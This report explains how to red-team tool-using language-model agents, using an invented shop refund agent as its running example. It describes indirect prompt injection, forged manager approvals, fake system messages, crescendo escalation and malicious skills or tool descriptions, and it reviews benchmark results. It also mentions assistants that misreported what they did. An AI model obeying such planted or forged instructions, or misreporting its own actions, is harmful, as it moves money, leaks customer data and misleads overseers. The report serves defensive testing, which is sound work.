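# Runtime red-teaming of language-model agents: testing whether an agent breaks its own rules under attack

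## What is being tested: an agent, its rules and the text it reads

Runtime red-teaming tests an AI agent by attacking it while it works and recording whether it breaks its rules. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to read files, send email, query databases or run commands. Its rules are what it must or must not do in a given deployment, and they come from the operator (the business that deploys it) or the developer of the underlying model. The agent framework is the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions, memory and standing instructions.

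The running example in this report is an invented online shop with an agent that handles refunds. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds, open a ticket for a manager and send email. The shop has given it two rules. It must not refund more than 100 dollars without a manager's approval, and it must not disclose one customer's data to another. These rules are ordinary. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer asked for a refund of an 899-dollar charge from a support agent with a 500-dollar limit, and the agent opened a ticket for a billing administrator instead of paying. The retail agent in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) may send invoices only to a verified email address, or as a masked copy, and must not reveal customer lists.

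### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a refund agent would go through the same steps.

Suppose a customer writes that a 60-dollar kettle arrived broken. The framework adds this message to the end of a longer text, called the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model. The model then either writes a final reply or requests a tool call, such as a lookup of the order. The model does not run tools itself, so the framework runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back. If the model then requests a 60-dollar refund, the framework issues it and adds the confirmation to the prompt, and the model writes its final reply to the customer. If the customer answers, the framework sends the model the new message along with all the earlier messages, tool calls and results. A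 single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt grows too long for the model to process at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

An agent's reply is separate from its actions. The agent can pay out 450 dollars and then write a polite message that doesn't mention it, so a tester who reads only the conversation can miss the payment.

### What the model reads

The context is everything in the prompt at the moment the model chooses its next step. Its parts have very different authors.

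| Text | Who writes it | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator or the developer | At the start |
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md | Whoever maintains the folder the agent works in | Usually at the start |
| Tool descriptions | The maker of each tool, often an outside company | At the start, though the list can change during a session |
| Skills | The skill's author, often a stranger on a marketplace | Name and description at the start, the rest when the task seems to call for it |
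| User messages | The customer | At each turn |
| Retrieved content and other tool results | Anyone who can write to an order note, an inbox or a web page | After each tool call |

The shop's two rules would normally be in the system prompt. Coding agents often get rules from a file as well. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a format for such files. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) explains that the format is plain Markdown with no required sections, that the file nearest to the edited code takes precedence where two conflict, and that an explicit instruction from the user overrides both. Kearns adds that these instructions should not replace access controls. The same applies to the refund limit. If the payment system rejected any refund above 100 dollars that lacked an approval code, an attacker could not get such a refund by persuading the agent. A rule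 that exists only in the prompt depends on the model's compliance, which a runtime test measures.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt at startup, the main file (SKILL.md) if the model selects the skill as relevant, and further files as needed. Suppose the shop installs a returns skill by an outside author, which prepares shipping labels. From then on, the author's text is in the same context as the shop's rules, and the skill's scripts run with whatever files, network access and passwords the agent already has. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the format's field for listing tools works as a pre-approval.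 In at least one major agent, it switches off the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs, which the model uses to choose tools. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the model treats the description as trusted context, so a malicious one can steer the agent's behaviour. Even if the shop's rules are perfectly drafted, the same prompt may contain a tool description from a label-printing company that nobody at the shop has read.

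### Why there is no firm boundary between instructions and data

The framework labels the parts of the prompt. In Codex, every item has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But a template then joins system instructions, user requests and tool outputs into one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) describe in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Only special markers in that sequence separate the parts; the model's architecture does not. Developers train models to respect the labels. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, this training reduces the risk but does not remove it, and researchers evaluated it mostly on models that were not deployed as agents.

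Older systems had the same weakness, but engineers were able to fix it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to it. Moving the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s stopped this. Databases can be protected in a similar way against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. With parameterised queries, the database engine cannot interpret the typed text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get such a fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused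 deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. For example, a customer who cannot move money directly might trick the refund agent into moving it.

In a direct attack, the customer tells the agent in a typed message that a manager has already agreed by phone to a 450-dollar refund. In an indirect prompt injection, the attack is in material the agent reads while working. For example, the customer might have written in the order's delivery-note field, days before, that management has approved 450 dollars for this account. When the agent looks up the order, the model receives that claim as part of the tool result.

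*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents against injection, explains that agents cannot simply ignore every instruction that arrives through a tool, because some are legitimate, such as a request to enter a code sent to an inbox. The problem is harder for the refund agent, because a manager's genuine approval also reaches it as text in a tool result, from the ticket system. The agent has to tell the real approval from the forged one by where the text came from and what the rules allow.

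*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) goes further and criticises the view of injection as "instructions hidden in data", at least for agents that deal with many parties. Its evidence includes a test on 8,400 emails. The emails came in pairs with the same professional body, differing in one clause that made one email assert authority and the other neutral. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier meant to flag injections, scored 0.59 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result covers one family of filters and one kind of email, and an assertion of authority is not always an attack. Still, it suggests that wording alone often doesn't show whether a text is dangerous to a given agent.

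The argument from architecture shows that an agent can break its rules under attack, but experiments are needed to measure how often a particular agent does.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Before the shop installs the returns skill, someone will probably ask whether it is "safe". The word covers at least three questions.

A static scan checks whether an agent's instructions, skills or tool descriptions are hostile or careless. It does this without running the agent, by searching for known patterns or having a model read the files. Pandey and colleagues scored malicious intent and risky capability separately in 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. They found 338 skills that looked suspicious or malicious, and 4,431 that showed some elevated capability, such as running shell commands or reading credentials. An honest skill for handling returns could belong to the larger group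 if it told the agent to read the full customer record when it needed only an address. *SkillSentry* (2026), a system for testing skills, describes the limits of scanning files in terms of reachability and causality: the agent may never reach a dangerous passage, and the advertised task may require a sensitive operation.

To find out what a skill does when it runs, the tester lets an agent use it in an isolated sandbox and records the processes, tool calls and network traffic. This is called detonation, a term from malware analysis. The record covers only that session, so it shows nothing from a script that never ran. The tester also has to separate the skill's effects from the agent's ordinary activity. *SkillSentry* does this by running the same task twice from matching starting states, once with the skill and once without it.

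Only runtime red-teaming tests whether an agent keeps its rules when someone tries to make it break them, and it tests the whole deployment. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) stresses that two users with the same model and nominally the same framework can get different behaviour because their sandbox settings, instruction files, stored passwords or memory differ. For example, a read-only folder in one user's deployment can block an attack that would succeed in another's.

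*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the published agent most similar to the refund agent, a retail agent with a written policy and 33 tools. A simulated customer, who has not seen the policy, presses for something it forbids and changes tactics after each refusal. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, without the required pre-approval. In a matching legitimate task, the customer asks for the refund on a gift card that is already on the account. Legitimate tasks are needed because an agent that refused every request would otherwise look perfectly secure.

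The three answers can differ. A clean scan of the returns skill doesn't show whether a customer can talk the agent into a 450-dollar refund, because the skill isn't used in that conversation. A skill may also contain an openly hostile sentence that this agent ignores. Parts that look harmless can also cause harm in combination. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool for running code. The post concludes that the risk belongs to the session, not to any single tool.

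Detonation and runtime red-teaming are easy to confuse when the attacker wrote the skill. Zhuang and colleagues gave agents ordinary requests with malicious skills installed, and recorded whether each agent carried out the harmful step or blocked it. This is a runtime test because it evaluates the agent, although the skill delivers the attack. The agents often completed the visible task and treated the harmful side effect as a normal part of the work.

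### What does not count as a break

A break is a run in which the agent does something a rule forbids, as shown by a success condition the tester set beforehand. For example, it is a break if the refund agent pays 450 dollars because of the forged delivery note. Some cases are hard to classify, but several related kinds of failure clearly do not count as breaks.

Agents can misbehave with no attacker present. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) examines whether customer-service agents pushed store credit, whether they disclosed that a refund to the card was possible, and whether they made claims that contradicted the actual policy. Such misconduct is serious and harms the customer. An agent that resists every attack might still behave this way, so a low attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of scenarios, that end in a break) is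 not evidence that it doesn't.

Agents also make mistakes that don't help an attacker. If the refund agent credits the wrong order while a customer is trying to extract another person's address, it has failed at its job, but the attacker has gained nothing. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) distinguishes such mistakes from policy violations. Its test uses cases from τ-bench, an existing benchmark of task completion, relabelled to centre on policy violations rather than task success.

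A customer might also persuade the refund agent to write a phishing email. Hofer and colleagues would class this as jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get past a model's safety training to obtain prohibited content. Neither of the shop's rules mentions phishing, so the run is a break only if another rule of the deployment covers it, perhaps one from the model's developer. A tester has to decide that in advance. Published tests differ on what counts as a break. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. The competition counted prohibited content as a policy violation, alongside leaks of confidential data, prohibited actions and the adoption of unauthorised objectives. Its overall success rate therefore combines harmful text with harmful actions, and the separate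 figures are more useful to someone protecting a refund agent.

### Origins

Red-teaming comes from military exercises and computer security, where a group plays the adversary against its own side. When the practice was extended to chatbots, the aim was to elicit forbidden text. HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardised such tests in 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) recounts a pilot exercise by the US standards institute NIST in autumn 2024, in which members of the public attacked three language models. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers soon demonstrated indirect prompt injection against working applications. Tests of agents followed in 2024. InjecAgent tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases of indirect injection, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 in roughly one case in four. AgentDojo,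 also from 2024, placed agents in simulated workspaces, banks, travel services and Slack channels, and paired ordinary tasks with malicious ones in more than 900 combinations. It then checked the state of the simulated environment, for instance whether money had moved. The models tested then are now outdated, but Hofer and colleagues still built their 2026 experiments on AgentDojo.

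## Setting up the test: the rules, the attacker and the environment

The shop's refund limit is an instruction to the agent. To test it, testers must also decide which event in a run counts as a violation, who tries to cause it, and where the run takes place. These decisions can greatly change the measured attack success rate, even if the agent stays the same.

### From a written rule to a scenario

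A scenario is a single test case consisting of a task, an environment, a rule and the forbidden outcome the attacker wants. The table presents the shop's two rules as scenarios, each with a legitimate task.

| | Refund limit | Customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | The shop pays out more than 100 dollars without a manager's approval | One customer receives another customer's data |
| What would show it | A refund call above 100 dollars and a matching payment in the ledger, at a moment when the order had no approved ticket | A reply or email to customer A containing the street address from customer B's record |
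| Legitimate task | Refund 450 dollars for a broken espresso machine after a manager has approved the ticket | Tell customer A where customer A's own parcel is going |

In the refund scenario, the customer asks for 450 dollars in both the attack and the legitimate task, and the two differ only in what the ticket system shows. An agent that looks up the ticket can pass both, but one that refuses every large refund will fail the legitimate task.

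*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) attaches a check of this kind to every rule. Its test agent books flights with eight tools under 20 rules. Each rule has a severity weight and a verifier that examines the conversation, the tool calls, the tool results and the database state. In one run, a customer asked for a flight without naming the departure city. The agent correctly asked for the city, but it also called the search tool without that required field. This broke a rule about tool inputs, and the conversation alone did not show the violation.

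*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of agents under a written company policy. It simulates an online shop and an airline, each with a database, a set of tools and a policy document in the agent's system prompt. A second language model plays the customer from a short script. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only final state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and checks that the agent's replies included any information the customer needed. To make sure only one final state was possible, the researchers ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote ambiguous scripts.

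In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the 115 shop tasks and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* now reports a ceiling of about 85% for text agents. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a 2026 extension, corrects incorrect expected actions and ambiguities that outside auditors found in the original tasks.

τ-bench's final database check can miss a broken rule, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that books a return without asking the customer to confirm leaves the same database as one that asks. A check on the shop's ledger would also miss a violation if a manager approved the refund an hour after the agent paid it, so the table specifies the moment of payment. τ-bench's tools enforce some rules and leave others to the agent. They return an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out the baggage allowance itself. A tester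 should likewise separate the shop rules that the payment system enforces from those left to the agent. For the enforced rules, the tester can still use the log to count the agent's attempts to break them.

### From an honest customer to a dishonest one

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, IBM researchers converted tasks from τ-bench, whose customers do not try to manipulate the agent, into a security test. For the airline, they ran an agent without any policy on all 50 tasks, listed what it did beyond the correct actions, and inspected each difference by hand. This left 20 tasks in which the customer's wish required a forbidden action, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate a customer before sensitive actions, along with a tool for doing so, which produced 30 more scenarios. Both methods would work for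 the refund agent. Running it once without its rules takes little effort and shows what the rules are preventing.

The attacker, CRAFT, consists of four language models. One picks out the parts of the policy that would block the attacker's request, another plans a false premise, a third lists facts to leave out, and the fourth talks to the agent. For example, CRAFT poses as a customer with a basic economy ticket, claims to have bought insurance, and does not mention a change of plans.

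Each scenario ran four times. With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of attempts on the airline scenarios, and at least once in 85.0% of those scenarios. A simulated customer who asked for the forbidden thing without any strategy succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. A well-known jailbreak text did worse, at 35.0%. CRAFT got GPT-4o to break the authentication rule much less often, in 2.5% of attempts (three of 120), but it got a weaker model, Qwen2.5, to break it in 31.7%.

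These models are now old, so their absolute failure rates are out of date. The baseline is more useful to someone designing a test today. The airline agent failed 42.5% of the time with a customer who wasn't trying to deceive it and 70% of the time with one who was. Without the first figure, readers would have attributed the whole 70% to the attack, although more than half of that rate was present without it.

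### Vague, conflicting and missing rules

The wording of the refund limit leaves open whether it applies to each payment, each order or each customer, so it is unclear whether the agent may grant five refunds of 90 dollars on one order. The data rule is also ambiguous. If the agent confirms that an email address has an account, it discloses something, but perhaps nothing the shop meant to protect. The operator should decide such cases before the test and write the decisions into both the agent's prompt and the success condition. Otherwise the test penalises the agent for breaking an interpretation of the rule that it was never given.

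Even a rule that people understand can be hard to check automatically. Mishra and colleagues first used a language model to judge whether agents followed four rules, including one that required explicit confirmation before a booking. Two human annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly on 208 cases, but the model agreed with them on 39.6% of those cases. The researchers then rescored the runs with fixed checks, which they concede may miss violations that depend on meaning.

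Rules can also conflict. Suppose the shop tells the agent to settle every complaint within the conversation. If a customer has a broken 450-dollar machine and no manager is on duty, the agent breaks one rule whatever it does, and the run tests the shop's rules more than the agent. The operator has to rank the two rules, but a ranking in the prompt may not be enough under attack. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* tested agents that were told the policy outranked everything else, and they did not act on this consistently. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before each step worked better, but CRAFT still succeeded within four attempts in more than 80% of scenarios.

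An attacker can exploit an exception to a rule by falsely claiming that it applies. CRAFT's false insurance story works because insured passengers may cancel. The refund limit has an exception for refunds a manager approves, and every attack on the limit described so far relies on a forged approval. Each exception therefore needs two scenarios with the same customer messages, one where the database supports the claim and one where it doesn't. If the agent behaves the same way in both, it isn't checking the claim against the database.

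Operators also assume some rules that they never write down. The shop probably expects refunds to go back to the card that paid, but if no rule requires this, an agent that sends the money to a new gift card has not broken a rule. Yao and colleagues measured how much agents rely on such defaults by removing the policy document from the prompt. GPT-4o's score in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, while its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, because airline rules are harder to guess. The refund agent may therefore follow an unwritten rule most of the time, for reasons the shop does not control. A tester can run the gift-card scenario without the written rule, then add the rule to the prompt and run it again.

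In larger companies, the rules may exist but be hard to find. Sierra built a simulated bank whose procedures are spread over 698 documents. When the test launched, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of tasks, and about 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. If an attack on such an agent succeeds, the agent may never have read the rule, so it is even more important to include legitimate tasks in the test.

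### Specifying the attacker

A success rate can't be interpreted without a description of the attacker. For the refund agent, the attacker might be a customer with one account and one genuine order. This customer can open ten conversations and can write in the chat and in the delivery-note field. They have read the refund terms on the website but have not seen the system prompt, and they see only the agent's replies and the money that arrives. If any of these details change, the result supports a different claim.

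Which of two agents is safer can depend on the attacker's position. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents against direct and indirect attacks, using 3,876 attack tasks derived from common uses and more than 60 written policies and regulations. Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent framework was more vulnerable to indirect attacks (55.7% succeeded, compared with 47.9% of direct ones). DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, an open agent framework, was more vulnerable to direct attacks (59.6%, compared with 41.7% of indirect ones). A shop worried about attacks from its own customers would choose the Gemini agent, and one worried about malicious instructions in order notes would choose the DeepSeek agent.

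The channel that carries an attack can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical attack text, either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the more vulnerable model in one channel was the less vulnerable in the other. The median model was only 1.4 percentage points worse than the output test alone suggested, so large hidden weaknesses were rare, but the output test could not identify which models had them. If the refund agent uses a label-printing company's tool, testing attacks in order notes does not cover attacks in that tool's description.

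How often an attack succeeds also depends on what the attacker knows. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied an attack that addressed GPT-4o and its user by name. The attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases with neutral wording and only slightly more often, 47.7%, with both names right, but a wrong user name cut the rate to 23.2%. Knowledge of the policy helped CRAFT much more. Its success rate fell from 70.0% to 55.0% without the component that analyses the policy. The simulated customer in TACT-Bench has not seen the policy, so success rates from the two tests describe attackers with different knowledge. The shop publishes its refund terms, so its tester should assume that the attacker has read them.

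The last part of the setup is how many attempts the attacker gets and what it learns from each. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections. This attacker did not know which defence the agent used or what the user had asked, and it learned only how often each version worked. PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injections, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. The earlier result of zero was correct, but only for the fixed attacks. A real customer who can see whether money arrives gets the same feedback as this attacker.

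| Study | Where the attacker writes | What the attacker knows | Attempts and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* | Chat | The whole policy | Four conversations of up to 30 turns; nothing carries over between them |
| Mishra and colleagues | Chat | Only the agent's replies | 50 conversations of up to eight turns, after training against the same agent |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Tool outputs | The user's and model's names | One fixed text, no feedback |
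| Ma and colleagues | Tool outputs | General types of defence | A small number of rewrites, with a count of successes |
| Chen and colleagues | Chat, tools, skills and the environment | No access to the model's internals | Up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent, then the same attack on every agent |

### AgentDojo as a worked case

In AgentDojo's simulated bank, for example, one user task is to pay a bill saved as a text file, and one injected task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

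1. The program loads an invented bank account with its past transactions and files.
2. It inserts the attack into a placeholder in data that the agent will read, such as the text of the bill.
3. The agent receives the user's request and the descriptions of 11 banking tools. The tools are ordinary program functions that read and change the simulated account.
4. When the agent has finished, one function compares the account before and after, and decides whether the agent did what the user asked.
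5. A separate function decides whether the attacker's goal came about, for example whether money went to the attacker.

Every user task includes a list of the tool calls that would solve it, so testers can place the attack in data the agent has to read. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed functions for the checks instead of a language model, because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the model judging it. For the same reason, they did not use a language model to simulate the tools.

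Each user task runs with each injected task in its environment. The 2024 release therefore had 629 cases: 40 × 6 in the workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in the bank. The version that Hofer and colleagues used had more. The results are the shares of user tasks solved without an attack, user tasks solved correctly under attack, and cases in which the attacker's goal was achieved.

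In 2024 every model solved less than 66% of AgentDojo's user tasks even without an attack, and the strongest single attack text succeeded against GPT-4o in nearly half of all cases and in 92% of those in the Slack environment. More capable models were often easier to attack, because weak ones failed at the attacker's task as well. Attacks placed in a tool's output now rarely succeed against some models, such as Gemini 3 Flash in the experiment by Sakib and colleagues. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites a study in which a simple sanitising filter reduced attack success to zero on four public agent benchmarks, and which concluded that the benchmarks need strengthening. A low success rate for AgentDojo's original attacks is now weak evidence that an agent is safe. The environments are still useful, and both Ma's and Sakib's teams built on them. NIST similarly concluded from its own experiments on agent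 hijacking that shared test frameworks need continuous improvement and that tests need to adapt to new systems.

Chen and colleagues criticise AgentDojo for using static, synthetic tools and for placing attacks at the end of tool outputs. The criticism about placement seems too harsh, because Hofer and colleagues describe placeholders inside realistic content such as email bodies. The criticism of the tools is fair in one respect, since a simulated bank with 11 tools is much simpler than a real one. Chen's team instead used more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce. Their whole project took about 16,000 hours of expert work, which is more than a shop testing one refund agent will put in.

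### Building a sandbox for the refund agent

The shop needs four simulated tools: order lookup, refunds, manager tickets and email. Their names, descriptions, inputs and output formats should match the real ones exactly, as they do in DTap, because a refund tool named "test_refund_unsafe" could make the agent more cautious in the test than it is in the real shop. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) tested the effect of adding threatening words to tool names while keeping the attack the same. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate barely changed, though the wording may have affected how well agents did their legitimate work. The attack success rate changed more on two other benchmarks.

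The next step is to create fake customer accounts. Each needs a plausible history of orders, addresses and emails, because an agent with an empty database has nothing to leak. DTap generates its user data from invented profiles so that the details are consistent.

Some of those details should be canaries, which are unique fake secrets whose appearance elsewhere proves a leak. For example, if customer B's address is 17 Quillhaven Row, and that address exists nowhere else in the test, its appearance in an email to customer A proves that the agent leaked it. Using a different address for each customer and each run also shows which record leaked and in which run. The canary should look like ordinary data, since a string such as "SECRET-CANARY-01" might make the agent more cautious. A missing canary does not prove that nothing leaked, because an agent can describe an address without quoting it.

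Attacks need somewhere to send money and data, and these destinations must have no effect outside the test. The attacker's email address should lead to a mailbox inside the sandbox, the attacker's website should lead to a server that only records requests, and refunds should go to an imitation ledger. These destinations should also appear to work. If the email tool returns an error whenever the agent writes to an outside address, the leak never completes, and the agent looks safer than it is.

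The log should include the full prompt at every step, each tool call with its inputs and result, and the state of the shop before and after. It should also record the versions of the model, the framework and the system prompt. Without all of this, a tester who finds a 450-dollar payment cannot trace it to the delivery note that caused it.

The tester resets everything after each run, including the agent's memory. DTap does this by running each service in a container, an isolated copy that can restart from a saved snapshot. Without a reset, the first successful attack leaves the order marked as refunded. The agent then refuses the second attack for that reason, and the tester records a refusal that has nothing to do with the rule.

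### The model, the framework or the live product

Testing the model alone takes the least work. The tester writes a prompt that already contains a poisoned tool result and looks at what the model does next. Ma and colleagues place InjecAgent close to this kind of test because it scores prepared inputs and does not run a full task with working tools. Such a test is quick to repeat when a new model comes out. But it leaves out the shop's prompt, the other tools and any confirmation step, and it cannot show whether the agent would have opened the poisoned order.

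Attack success rates depend on the agent's framework as well as its model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.7% of tasks in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw. For direct attacks the rates were 58.8% and 38.6%. Part of the gap may come from the attacks themselves, since the researchers developed them on a stand-in agent running a similar model, GPT-5.1, and their example of a stand-in uses the Agents SDK. Even so, none of these rates describes GPT-5.2 alone, and AgentTrap's tests of malicious skills also found that the framework changes results. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, sensibly names model and framework together, so GPT-5.1 appears in it as two targets.

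Testing the live product exercises the real filters, limits and data that customers encounter, but a successful attack does real harm. Calls to real tools can be irreversible, and a tester who persuades the live refund agent to pay 450 dollars triggers a real payment. The tester usually cannot reset the system or read its log, and the operator may update the model during the test. Yang and colleagues built a tool that tests deployed agents through conversation alone. It confirms leaks with canaries and uses stopping rules to limit cost, because hosted agents charge for use and restrict the number of requests.

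Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* warns against asking an agent what it did instead of keeping a log. Its testers planted an injection in a web page and had consumer assistants fetch it. They relied on their own server's records because assistants in two earlier tests had misreported their behaviour.

A live test needs permission from everyone whose systems it touches. For the refund agent, this means the shop and probably also the company that hosts the agent, the model's developer and the payment provider, whose terms may forbid attacks even when the shop consents. The agreement should name the test accounts, cap the refund amounts and give someone the power to stop the test. Both "customers" in a data-leak scenario should be accounts the tester owns, so that a successful attack exposes no real person's data. The tester should remove any planted text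 afterwards, including the order note, because an agent working for someone else may read it later.

For most purposes, the best choice is a staging copy that connects the shop's real prompt, model, framework and settings to the simulated tools. A few agreed checks on the live system can then confirm that the copy matches it.

### When a broken test looks like a safe agent

A run in which nothing bad happens counts in the agent's favour, even if the attack never reached the agent. A broken test produces many such runs. For example, if the agent looked up the order without loading the delivery note that contains the attack, the run doesn't show whether it would have resisted. DTap's attack system distinguishes injections the agent didn't see from those it rejected, and testers should do the same by searching the logged prompt for the attack text.

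The agent may also never reach the point where the rule applies. One of the rules in *PROBE* limits the number of passengers in a booking. The attacker repeatedly asked for eight seats, but the agent never called the booking tool, so the check could not find a violation. More than 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches. In one trained attacker's runs, it searched 461 times and booked three times. The agent had a clean record on the passenger limit, but the test didn't show whether it would have kept the rule. A clean record also means little if the attacker is weak. Scripted conversations exposed breaks of one of the 20 rules, while the best trained attackers exposed breaks of 11 under the same fixed checks.

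*Render Before Reading* (2026), which used AgentDojo to study a defence, had a similar result. No attack succeeded in the trials with the default prompt, but the records showed that the agent had often put off payments because details were missing. The study's second measure also counts attempts at the harmful action with wrong or incomplete details. For example, a refund agent that tries to pay 450 dollars but mistypes the order number has not resisted the attack, even though the payment fails.

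Simulating actions can hide rule breaks as well. In one agent study, the measured result rose when the commands were actually executed. Faults can also make an agent look more competent than it is. The maintainers of the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard at Princeton removed one agent's results in December 2025 because its framework contained examples from the test.

The remedy is a control run in which the tester expects the forbidden outcome to happen. Hofer and colleagues note that AgentDojo can give the agent the injected task as an ordinary user request, to see whether the agent can complete it at all. For the refund agent, the tester would remove the two rules from the prompt and ask for the 450 dollars. If the agent still does not pay, or if it pays and the check does not register a break, the test is faulty, and the tester should discard any results so far that showed zero breaks.

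## Producing the attacks: fixed sets, human testers and automated search

Once a control run has shown that the forbidden outcome can happen and that the check detects it, the tester needs attacks. These can come from a fixed set written in advance, from people who invent them while testing the agent, or from a program that searches for them. The sources differ greatly in cost, and an agent that withstands attacks from one may fail against attacks from another.

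### How attacks work

In a claimed-authority attack, the attacker says that someone with the power to approve an action has already approved it. The forged approvals of the 450-dollar refund are an example. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest run by Lambda, a cloud-computing company, and UC Berkeley, in which 22 teams each built an attacking agent and a defending agent on the same open model. The organisers sorted the 1,433 winning attacks into ten clusters. Four clusters, which held 46% of the attacks, worked in several unrelated scenarios. One of these was fake pre-approval, in which the attacker invents a memo, cites an approval code and asks for automatic processing. It beat both an agent that approves expenses and one that reorders industrial supplies. The other six clusters each stayed mostly within one scenario, so the shop also needs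 attacks written for its own rules.

In a false-context attack, the attacker gives the agent a false account of its situation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists fake system messages that add an exception to a rule, text that imitates the model's own reasoning and ends by approving the harmful action, and fake notices that a new session has begun. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes another variant as common. In this variant, the attacker presents the harmful action as a step the agent must complete before it can do what the user asked.

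In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless question and moves a little further with each message, so that no single message looks like a request to break a rule. Yang and colleagues' attack library includes a version called crescendo. After a refusal, it goes back to an earlier point in the conversation and tries a different continuation. The shop's customers cannot rewind a chat this way, although they can open a new one.

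Indirect prompt injection is a way of delivering an attack, and the injected text can use claimed authority or false context. The agent usually still needs the material around the attack. If the refund agent threw away every order record with a suspicious delivery note, it could not serve honest customers. The harmful action may also look like part of the job. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an assistant sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read, and the user misses the deadline.

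Some attacks are barely disguised. In Lambda's contest, 15% of the winning attacks were under about 100 characters long, and many read like ordinary questions. A filter that blocked such messages would also block messages from customers.

### Fixed sets

The attack texts published with AgentDojo are a fixed set. Running a fixed set costs little more than the model's usage fees, and the tester can run identical attacks on two agents, or on one agent before and after a change. The shop could build its own set from every attack that has worked on the refund agent and rerun it whenever the model or the prompt changes. This is probably the best use of a fixed set, because it shows whether an old weakness has returned.

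Fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note that many defences first reported as effective later proved weak on other attacks and datasets. One reason is that developers train on known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and gave AI companies the winning attacks on their models to help them make those models more robust. A later model that resists these attacks may have learned to recognise them without becoming better at resisting new ones.

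Organisers therefore keep some material private. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on an open model but not on any of the closed ones. Lambda's contest used ten public scenarios, then 21 hidden ones. Two teams moved at least 13 places between the two rankings. The team that fell had built an attacker that recognised the type of scenario and chose a specialised attack for it, while the team that rose had used general methods.

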